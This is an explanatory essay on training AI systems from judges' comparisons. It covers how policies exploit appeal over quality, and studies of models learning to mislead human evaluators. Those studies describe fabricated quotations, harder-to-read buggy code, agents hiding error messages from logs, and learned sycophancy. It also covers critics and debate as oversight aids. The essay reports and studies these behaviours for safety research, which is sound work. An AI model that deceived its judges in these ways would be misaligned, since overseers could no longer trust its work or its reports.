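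Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to the same prompt. Their quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 and their appeal with a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated. A judge who adds the two together, with no random error, picks the best-looking answer. On average, the share of the winner's advantage that consists of real quality is:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of appeal) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

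On average, the answer the misled judge picks is 0.8 better than a typical answer in quality and 3.2 better in appeal. A judge who saw only quality would have picked an answer 1.8 better in quality. So the misled judge still improves quality, but by less than half as much.

Training repeats this selection many times, and quality's share of the winner's advantage can shrink. When a policy is near the limit of its ability, its answers can't vary much in quality, but they can still vary in tone, length and layout. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.2 while that of appeal stays at 2, quality makes up only 1% of the winner's advantage. Increasing appeal may also lower quality, for example when a policy learns to leave out a warning that makes its answer look less certain.

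After too much training, OpenAI's policies wrote garbled summaries that the reward model scored highly but that people could see were bad. If training produces answers that fool people too, the problem is more serious, because judges would approve of them and developers who checked a sample might not notice the flaws.

### Approving wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. It used tasks with known answers to measure separately how often a model was right and how often people thought it was right.

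In one task, a language model answered a question about a long story by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers trained the models with rewards meant to resemble human approval. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one of them trained on comparisons by ordinary chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

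Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten. They judged one answer at a time instead of comparing two, so the experiment measures how training on approval changes the answers, not whether comparing them would have protected the judges from mistakes.

After training, people approved more of the answers, but barely more of them were correct. The share of wrong answers about stories that people accepted rose from a little under half to about two-thirds, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from about 30% to nearly half. Most of the judges made more mistakes judging the trained models' answers, even though they spent at least as long on them.

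The trained models made their errors harder to find. On the stories, they invented convincing quotations and statistics, and argued consistently for the wrong option, whereas the untrained model had often contradicted itself. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so people relied more on running tests, and the programs often passed every test people wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less.

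### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training caused much of the effect. The training code cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models weren't given the story at all, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

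They then corrected the setup for the reward model that had learned from chatbot users. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and made other changes to bring the training closer to normal practice. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from letting the models read the full story.

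*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. They consider the setup realistic because people who are short of time can't check a long text either.

Both sides agree that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but they disagree about how often ordinary training does so. In terms of the model above, training could improve only the appeal of the original policy's answers. The policy couldn't improve their quality because it couldn't read the story, and the reward model couldn't have detected an improvement anyway. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of what happens when neither the policy nor the judge can tell what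 is right, but poor evidence about training in which both can.

Some uncertainty remains about the corrected version because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human judges. Their model gave fewer wrong answers, but nobody has measured whether people found those wrong answers more convincing than before. They also examined the programming experiment only briefly. About a third of the programming problems were cut short too, and a tight length limit may have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programs.

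### Judges who see only part of what happened

Even a judge with enough knowledge and time can be misled if they can't see everything the system did, as with the robot that only appeared on camera to grasp an object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses this problem mathematically and describes two ways in which training can go wrong.

One possible failure is called deceptive inflation, in which an AI agent makes the judge overestimate how well the agent has done. For example, an agent installs software by typing commands, and the judge sees only a log of the output. If an installation fails, an error message appears in the log, unless the agent has hidden it. A judge who prefers clean logs then rewards the agent for hiding errors.

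Even a careful judge can teach an agent to hide its errors. Suppose that half of all installations fail and that an untrained agent hides the error in one failure out of 20. For every 100 installations, there are 50 clean logs from successes and 2.5 from hidden failures, so a clean log means success about 95% of the time. The judge is right to prefer clean logs from this agent, but training on that preference teaches the agent to hide every error. All 100 logs are then clean, and only half of them come from successes, so a clean log is no longer evidence that the installation worked.

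The other failure is overjustification, in which a policy does worse work to avoid being underestimated. In a second example, the installation program normally logs only errors, so the log is empty whether the agent installed the software successfully or skipped the installation. The agent can prove that it did the work by switching on a detailed log, and it may learn to do so even though the judge finds long logs tiresome and would be better off without one. A chatbot that pads a correct answer with a long account of how carefully it worked would be doing something similar.

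These deliberately simple examples show what training can reward, not how often real systems behave this way. They also show that more knowledgeable judges alone can't solve the problem, because an expert who sees the same clean log has no more evidence of a hidden failure than a novice does.

### Letting the judge abstain

Judges can be asked to say when they can't tell which alternative is better, as the judges of the robot clips could by pressing "can't tell". This helps only if they know that they can't tell.

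In the model of quality and appeal, suppose a judge abstains whenever the perceived difference between the alternatives is less than 0.5 in either direction.

| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the judge has to choose | 60% | 31% |
| Judge abstains | 37% | 34% |
| Right when the judge chooses not to abstain | 64% | 24% |

In case one, abstaining removes some of the guesses, so the remaining verdicts are slightly better. In case two, abstaining makes the remaining verdicts worse. Half of the judges don't hesitate, because the more appealing alternative seems clearly superior to them. The judges who hesitate and abstain are more often the ones who have partly noticed the real difference in quality, and the developer loses their verdicts.

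People who compare long factual answers seem to miss many of their own mistakes. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) inserted factual errors into one answer in each pair of long factual answers, so the other was always better. Three non-experts compared the answers and could call a tie, which they did in 18% of comparisons. When they picked a winner, they were wrong 23% of the time, so they unknowingly chose the worse answer in about 19% of all comparisons, about as often as they called a tie.

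Training a model can also make judges surer of their mistakes. Wen and colleagues asked people how confident they were that each answer was correct. After the model was trained, people accepted more of its wrong answers about stories with complete confidence. For programs, most of the increase was at 75% confidence, perhaps because people know code often has hidden bugs. The payments discouraged people from saying they were unsure, so they may have reported more confidence than they felt.

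Judges who know they can't tell which alternative is better may also be too quick to abstain. The calculus novices knew they didn't understand the mathematics, but if they had all abstained, Jones and Alcock would have lost a ranking that agreed fairly well with the experts'. Such verdicts are worth keeping if the work that appeals to the judges also tends to be better, and the novices had no way of knowing whether it did.

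Abstention also affects what the policy learns. If developers drop the pairs the judge is unsure about, a wrong answer earns nothing when it leaves the judge unsure but earns a win when it convinces the judge. If they count abstentions as ties, the answer that leaves the judge unsure earns half a win, which is still less than a convincing one earns. Either way, the policy gains by convincing the judge, which it can do by giving a better answer or by hiding what is wrong with a worse one.

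## Whether a judge's comparisons can train a system better than the judge

A judge who has never seen excellent work may still help to train a system that produces it. Suppose a tourist asks two people the way to the station. One says "north", and the other says "north, about ten minutes on foot". Both answers are mediocre, but the second is slightly better because it is more specific. Now suppose a chatbot already gives better directions than either person, including street names. Training it to imitate the second answer would make its directions worse, but training it on the difference between the two answers would teach it to be more specific, which may improve its directions further.

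The judge only has to point in the right direction. The chatbot has to supply the rest, since neither answer contained a street name.

Direct preference optimisation trains a system to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so whatever the two answers have in common largely cancels out.

### Three headings are better than two

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) first tested the idea on something they could count, the number of bold headings in an answer. They treated more headings as better, then took a small language model that averaged 5.9 per answer and trained it on answers that had only two or three.

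| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with three headings to another | 6.1 |

Training by imitation reduced the number of headings towards three, while training on the comparisons raised it far past three, until the model was turning nearly every word into a heading. Comparisons can therefore take a system well beyond both alternatives, but these contained no information about when to stop adding headings.

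### Learning from smaller models

The main experiment used Tülu 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, before its preference training. The model being trained is called the student, and the models it learns from are called its teachers. Tülu's developers had collected answers from many large models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small models of the same family and always treated the larger model's answer as the better one, without anyone reading either answer.

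The student's average score on 11 benchmarks was 57.2 before this training.

| Training pairs | Preferred model's own score | Student's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu's original data, scored by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

In the second row, the clearest case, the preferred model scored 11.4 points lower than the student on average, but the student still gained 2.1 points. On a test of school mathematics, the two teachers scored 66.2 and 39.2, and the student rose from 76.0 to 79.8.

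Some of the other gains are less surprising. The third set of pairs raised the student's score on harder mathematics problems from 31.2 to 42.6, but the preferred model scored 63.1, so the student was only catching up. The other two preferred models were also better than the student on that benchmark.

In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers by older, weaker chatbots. The model's average score on eight benchmarks was 63.9 before this training. It fell to 56.1 when the model imitated the preferred answers, and rose to 64.5 when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

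Always picking the larger model's answer is like using a judge that knows only which model wrote each answer. This rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, and the student did about as well when trained on GPT-4o's labels instead. So training can work even when the compared answers are worse than the student's own and the verdicts are rough. The experiment didn't test a weak judge that reads both answers and may be misled by the more appealing one.

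### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler learner, which uses logistic regression to sort points into two classes. Each model is an arrow, and so is the perfect model. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the perfect one:

accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

A student with 80% accuracy has an arrow 36° from the correct direction. Teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy have arrows 54° and 72° from it. Training moves the student's arrow in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's.

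If each teacher's arrow has length 1, its component toward the perfect model is the cosine of its angle, which is 0.59 for the better teacher and 0.31 for the worse one. The difference is 0.28, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student, so it pushes the student toward the perfect model.

The rest of each arrow points elsewhere and represents the teacher's errors. Subtracting leaves some of these errors too, and they do most harm when they resemble the student's own. Training helps at first if:

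(cosine of better teacher − cosine of worse teacher) × (1 − student's cosine²) > student's cosine × overlap

The overlap measures how closely the leftover errors align with the student's. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually tiny. With the accuracies above, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to improve the student.

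The theorem assumes that a perfect solution exists, that the data spread evenly in every direction, and that training stops in time. The claim about most teacher pairs also assumes the teachers' errors are random. In a calculation with the same accuracies, if all the errors are unrelated, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%, and training that never stops eventually lowers it to about 57%, which is worse than either teacher. If the leftover errors have a correlation of more than about 0.16 with the student's own, training makes the student worse from the start.

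Real language models gained several points, so the theorem helps explain why the direction can be right but not why the gains were so large.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Two groups repeated the result in 2026 on tasks that need step-by-step reasoning. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only teachers that scored below the student, Qwen3 8B. The student's average on four benchmarks rose from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on the pair of teachers. The researchers then trained a separate copy on each of three pairs and merged the changes, which raised the score to 79.3. This fits the picture of arrows, since unrelated errors from different teachers should partly cancel. But training one copy on all the data at once reached only 74.9, so how the pairs are combined also matters.

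Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, compared training a student model on weak and strong preference pairs. In the weak pairs, a 7B model's solution was preferred to a 3B model's, and nobody checked the answers. The strong pairs came from DeepSeek-R1, a much better model, with correct solutions preferred to incorrect ones. The student improved by about the same amount with either set, but training it to imitate the 7B model's solutions made it worse.

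A third group, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), had much less success. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they trained six students on answers from many models, with an AI judge picking the winners, and all six improved on average. When the answers came only from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, half of the students got worse, and the rest stayed the same or improved much less. Other pairs of models did little better. Some of the preferred models were far stronger than the students, so weak answers can't be the whole problem. The researchers blame relying on a single fixed pair.

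### A weak judge and a strong student

An earlier line of research asked what happens when the verdicts themselves come from a weak judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, used a small model as a stand-in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. They then calculated:

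share of gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (large model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% right, the student 65%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

| Task | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | From near 0 to over 40%, best when the two models were close in size |
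| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The last task matters most for comparison feedback. The weak model compared pairs of ChatGPT answers, and the strong model learned to be a reward model from those comparisons. The strong model only slightly outperformed the weak one. When the weak model was much smaller, the strong model often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen all the data once, because it was learning the weak model's mistakes.

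Burns and colleagues found partial remedies. On the language benchmarks, rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and strongest student. For the reward model, first training the student on the text of the answers, ignoring which ones had won, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the total to 30 to 40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

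Jan Leike, one of the researchers, said in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the poor result was some evidence that RLHF will not scale once people become the weak supervisors. Leike added that people differ from small models, so this is an analogy, not proof.

Burns and colleagues could not explain why results were so much worse for reward modelling than for the language benchmarks. They mainly hoped that a strong model would already know a lot about the task, so the weak labels would only have to draw that knowledge out. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the same idea as eliciting latent knowledge. This approach may work less well for preferences, which partly reflect the taste of the people who gave them. A model can know more than its teacher about whether a sentence is true, but not much more about which of two decent answers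 a contractor liked.

A newer study fits this explanation. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8B reward models on the verdicts of 1B and 1.7B models, using six collections of human preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness. One 8B model recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between the small model and a large model trained on the correct labels. Such a figure is possible when that gap is small, which means extra ability adds little.

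Le and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the gains carry over to other datasets, where they were often smaller or disappeared. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new pairs from the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another dataset about harmlessness. Another student, trained with the confidence method, was 0.39 points worse than its teacher on a dataset it had not seen. Keeping the student's internal representations close to what they were before this training usually helped, but one student trained that way was 4.69 points better than its teacher on one unfamiliar dataset and 2.61 points worse on another.

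### Judging easy problems and training on hard ones

Developers can collect good verdicts on easy problems instead of accepting poor verdicts on hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) assumes that people can supervise easy problems well. The researchers train an evaluator on whole solutions or individual steps from those problems. The evaluator then picks the best of several attempts at a hard problem, or serves as the reward model for training the policy on hard problems. The researchers report that this supervision carries over to harder problems.

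A system trained on a judge's comparisons could most plausibly surpass the judge when hard work consists of the same kinds of steps as easy work. Dividing both sides of an equation by zero is a mistake in homework and in a research paper. But a plan for a ten-year drug trial can fail in ways that never arise in a student's lab project, and the training data for a reward model trained on lab projects would include no verdicts on those failures. The students in Le and colleagues' study had trouble with a much smaller change, a different style of prompts and answers.

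### When comparisons can take a system past its judge

These experiments suggest that a system can surpass its judge if the judge's verdicts are right more often than chance, if their errors don't follow a pattern the system can exploit, and if "better" means the same thing beyond the range the judge has seen.

A student can improve even when the verdicts it trains on are not very accurate. Sun and colleagues checked their rule, which prefers the larger model's answer, against known answers. On the reasoning tasks, when exactly one answer in a pair was right, the rule picked it only about 66% of the time, and the student still improved. But it does matter which answer the student is trained to prefer. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the pairs, the average fell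 to 63.2.

In a stranger result, Lee and colleagues found that training a student to prefer right answers to wrong ones on mathematics problems raised its score from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones also raised its score. They conclude that the student learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the final answer. But pairs in which both answers were right, or both wrong, also helped, so some of the gain may come from extra training on such solutions rather than from the verdicts. A higher benchmark score doesn't prove that the student learned what the comparisons were meant to teach.

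Training on accurate verdicts does not always improve the student. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, training a student to prefer a 72B model's answers to those of a 14B or 32B model made the student worse. They suspect that both answers were much better than the student's own, and that training made both less likely.

Errors that follow a pattern are a bigger danger. Suppose the preferred model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the rejected model in 30%. A student that looks only for bullet points can then predict the winner 75% of the time, by a formula that Curci and colleagues derive:

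accuracy = 50% + half the difference between the two rates

More data from the same two models won't help, because the difference between them stays the same. In one of the researchers' datasets, the preferred answer was the longer one 82% of the time. In another, a simple program could perfectly separate preferred from rejected mathematics answers by their formatting, which is a form of appeal. When the researchers used nine models instead of two, still without a judge, three of four students did better, though not nearly as well as with judged data.

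The pattern can also be invisible in any single pair. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, made about half of its preference data by pairing answers from Qwen3 32B with worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7B version by asking it factual questions and then telling it that its correct answers were wrong. It gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

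The larger Qwen model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the student seems to have learned this difference along with the difference in quality. A student trained on the Qwen pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the pairs were reversed. The pairs contained no clear examples of giving in, and the preferred answers did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones, so a careful judge could have approved every verdict and missed the problem. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help. Data from many models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winners, had less than half the effect.

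Burns and colleagues found that students surpassed their teachers more easily when the teachers' errors were hard to imitate. Human judges' errors may be easier to imitate than small models' errors, because language models learn from so much human writing that they can probably predict human mistakes well.

A direction of training that improves answers at first may later make them worse. For example, a chatbot's instructions for getting to the station improve as they become more specific, but only up to a point, and describing every lamp post is too much. The model that wrote 81 headings also went too far. Fresh comparisons of the system's new answers can catch this while the judge can still see that they have got worse. Once the answers are too advanced for the judge to assess, nobody may notice that the direction is no longer right.

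Two models may also differ in ways that make neither one better. Sun and colleagues found that training on preferences between two search agents from one family made the student worse, even though the preferred agent was the larger one. They suspect that the two agents had trained in different simulated environments and learned different things.

### Why benchmarks may flatter the method

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with known answers, which researchers use in ways that would be impossible on a task nobody can assess. Geng and colleagues knew from benchmarks that the larger models were better. Curci and colleagues ranked their nine models by benchmark scores. Burns and colleagues checked their students against correct labels many times while developing their methods, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Without known answers, a developer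 would have to guess which teacher is better and when to stop training.

Burns and colleagues point out that their large student models had probably read material similar to the benchmark questions, written by people who knew the answers. Drawing out that knowledge may be much easier than drawing out an ability that no person has demonstrated.

A benchmark also measures only what its designers thought to include. Asking each question once would not have shown that Olmo 3 had become more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

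Leike suggests a partial way to measure progress without an answer key. Researchers can take an answer of unknown quality and add a flaw to it, so they know which of the two versions is worse. They can then check whether a reward model prefers the original. Leike says it is difficult to make these flaws resemble the ones that occur naturally.

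## Ways to help a judge compare

Krumdick and colleagues found that their AI judges made far better comparisons when they could consult a correct answer. When nobody has the correct answer, the judge needs other help. Researchers have tried giving judges tools for checking facts and code. They have also had other AI systems criticise the alternatives, argue about them, or break the comparison into smaller ones.

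In the model of quality and appeal, help is useful if it lets the judge see more of the real difference in quality. However, a convincing but mistaken criticism of the better answer lowers that answer's appeal, and the judge may then pick the worse one with more confidence than before.

### Searching the web and running code

Findeis and colleagues built an AI judge that can search the web and run code. A language model first decides whether a tool would help compare the two answers. To check a factual answer, the judge splits it into single claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, and searches the web for support. To check code, it writes and runs tests. It then reads the results for both answers and picks one. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge picks instead.

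The table shows how often judges picked the better answer.

| Pairs | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short instructions | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 38% | 72% |

On the programming problems, every judge without tools did worse than chance. The correct programs came with the problems, while GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. The researchers suspect that the judges favored the incorrect programs because they preferred the style of a model like themselves. Running the code removed any advantage from style, since style doesn't affect whether a program passes a test.

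On factual answers, detailed instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 78%, and the tools added only two more points. One of the instructions was for GPT-4o to write its own answer before comparing.

The results for mathematics were mixed. On school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o judging with detailed instructions and no tools did better than all of them. On another mathematics test, the tools helped. On simple programming tasks, where judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools reduced their accuracy by up to 9%, perhaps because running the code sometimes went wrong.

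Findeis and colleagues also looked at 30 mistakes the judge made on general tasks. In nine, it had picked the wrong tool, for example by fact-checking two answers when the better one was a refusal to help with something unsafe. In 18, it was wrong with or without tools.

A tool helps only if a search or test can settle the question. A web search may confirm every fact in two research plans without showing which plan is more likely to succeed. Even for facts, the judge relies on a language model to interpret the search results, and that model can misread them.

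### Criticism from another model

A judge who can't find a flaw may still recognise it when someone points it out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) by training language models to criticise summaries. People who read these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The researchers' measurements suggested that even large models sometimes detected flaws in an answer but left them out of their criticisms.

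McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, moved on to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors added bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, and a model learned to find them. It caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human judges had rated flawless.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues could control how thoroughly it searched, and more thorough searches found more real bugs but also produced more false reports. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

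A simple calculation shows why this trade-off matters for comparisons. Suppose one of two programs has a serious bug, and the critic examines each program separately. The judge believes everything the critic reports, picks the program with no reported bug, and tosses a coin if the critic reports bugs in both or neither. Then:

chance of a correct comparison = 50% + (chance of catching the real bug − chance of inventing one in the sound program) / 2

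| Critic | Catches the real bug | Invents a bug in the sound program | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 5% | 73% |
| Thorough | 90% | 20% | 85% |
| Overeager | 95% | 60% | 68% |

The overeager critic catches the most bugs but helps the judge least. A judge who can check each reported bug would do better, because they could dismiss the imaginary ones. If the judge can't check, developers need to know how often the critic invents bugs as well as how many real ones it catches.

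Leike, who worked on both studies, describes a more direct test in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Without running the code, people tried to distinguish programs that had passed a set of tests from programs that had failed. They did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference could have been noise. The critic had become much better at catching bugs, roughly as much as if its initial training had used 30 times more computing power, but only on the same kind of planted bugs it had trained on.

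In the same talk, Leike describes a way to make answers easier to check. Researchers trained one model to solve school mathematics problems correctly and convince a small AI judge that its solutions were right. They trained another to convince the judge of wrong solutions, while the judge learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. People then had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. As the training went on, people became faster and more accurate at judging the first model's solutions. When the researchers instead trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions.

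Wen and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that training made mistakes harder for people to spot. But the honest model solved fewer problems than it probably could have with ordinary training. Leike suspects this was because it had to do all its thinking in the text the judge checked. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the researchers have to know which solutions are wrong.

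A judge may also be unable to tell whether a criticism is fair. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes adding a criticism of the criticism, and so on, on the theory that each is easier to assess than the one before. For example, one reviewer might say that a proof fails at step nine, and a second might reply that the first misread that step. The judge then has to check only that step. The paper's experiments with people and AI systems gave encouraging results. The method works if the dispute narrows, but two reviewers can also disagree about something as hard as the original question.

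### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more formal contest in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems take turns arguing for different answers, and a judge decides which one won. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each system has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, and each can respond to an unfair accusation. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

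Debate could also let a judge settle questions that are too large to check in full. Suppose a conclusion rests on two claims, each of those rests on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level has about a million claims. But a debater who says the conclusion is false has to say which of the two claims beneath it is wrong, then which of the two beneath that one. After 20 steps, the debaters are arguing about a single claim that the judge can check.

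Irving and colleagues proved an idealised version of this using complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. A judge who can quickly check a written solution can decide the problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could decide every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is probably much larger.

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that could see only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

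Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story that only the debaters had read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

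Most of the benefit may have come from those quotations, because a judge who hasn't read the story learns a lot from a genuine passage. The result is good evidence that debate can give judges information they lack, but weaker evidence that it helps judges who have all the information and can't make sense of it.

Later studies found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who already had opinions about COVID-19 judged factual claims after reading either a debate or a single AI adviser's arguments. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while the adviser lowered it by 1.3%. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

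*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what each judge believed before the debate, to separate existing knowledge from the effect of the debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase could easily be due to chance. Judges who were very confident after the debate were more often right, so a developer could give their verdicts more weight. AI judges weaker than the debaters did not improve.

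*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate can help weak AI judges. Its tasks included programming and visual puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. This setup is relevant to training on a judge's verdicts, since developers can usually show the judge the work. The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks, and neither is a reason to expect the same result on a new task.

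Debate also made little or no difference on a harder problem, spotting AI safety research whose code someone has subtly sabotaged. People do poorly at this. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that an AI judge working alone did about as well as one that heard a debate.

Debaters can also win by being persuasive. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested this by giving one side rhetorical strategies in debates with human judges and questions that had known answers, and concluded that cognitive biases compromise debate. An opponent can point out a factual mistake, but may find it harder to undo the effect of a confident style, especially if the judge doesn't notice the effect. Khan and colleagues had a more hopeful result, since judges in their study became more accurate when the researchers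 made the debaters more persuasive.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A false argument can also win because nobody knows where it goes wrong. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, described how researchers discovered this. When Irving was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems. Barnes repeatedly found ways for the dishonest side to win and changed the rules to prevent them, but none of the changes stopped one strategy.

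The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake, though neither debater knew where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater could say that there must be a flaw, but the other could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

This strategy defeats the method of narrowing a dispute to a single claim. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, an honest debater who has to guess which step to challenge will usually pick a sound one and lose. The judge could learn to distrust long arguments, but would then also reject the many true conclusions that need them.

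An honest debater may also know the right answer without being able to explain it. Irving points out that people often reach an answer by intuition and make up the reasoning afterwards, and that AI systems do this too. A system could have a reliable sense that a bridge design is unsafe and still lose to an opponent that presents 40 pages of plausible calculations.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits a newer set of rules, called prover-estimator debate, with progress on this problem. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues about that claim.

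The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. It can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

The argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion, even though the estimator hasn't rejected any single step. A prover that can't identify which step is wrong will have difficulty showing that any particular estimate is mistaken.

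But an honest prover with a sound 100-step argument could face the same 37%. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires that true conclusions have arguments that still work when the estimates are slightly off. An argument from several independent lines of evidence may meet this condition, while one that needs every step in a long chain to hold may not.

Irving says in the interview that "we don't have a good solution". Current experiments may also miss the problem because, according to Irving, AI systems can debate for only a few turns before their accuracy falls, whereas people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points. He expects obfuscated arguments to affect other methods of assisted judging too, because all of them reward a system for convincing a judge of limited ability.

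### Splitting one comparison into many

Some work is hard to compare mainly because there is so much to read. A judge would have to spend days reading a novel before comparing two summaries of it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote and compared summaries of one piece at a time, so they could train the model without having read the book.

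The researchers had people read whole books and rate the final summaries from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and about 15% got a 5, which was impressive in 2021 but well below the ratings for summaries written by people. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events and left out what connected them.

This weakness comes partly from the method. Suppose a detective finds a glove in chapter two, and it identifies the murderer in chapter thirty. A judge who compares two summaries of chapter two can't know that the glove matters, and may prefer the summary that leaves it out. The final summary can then fail to explain the ending even if every comparison was reasonable.

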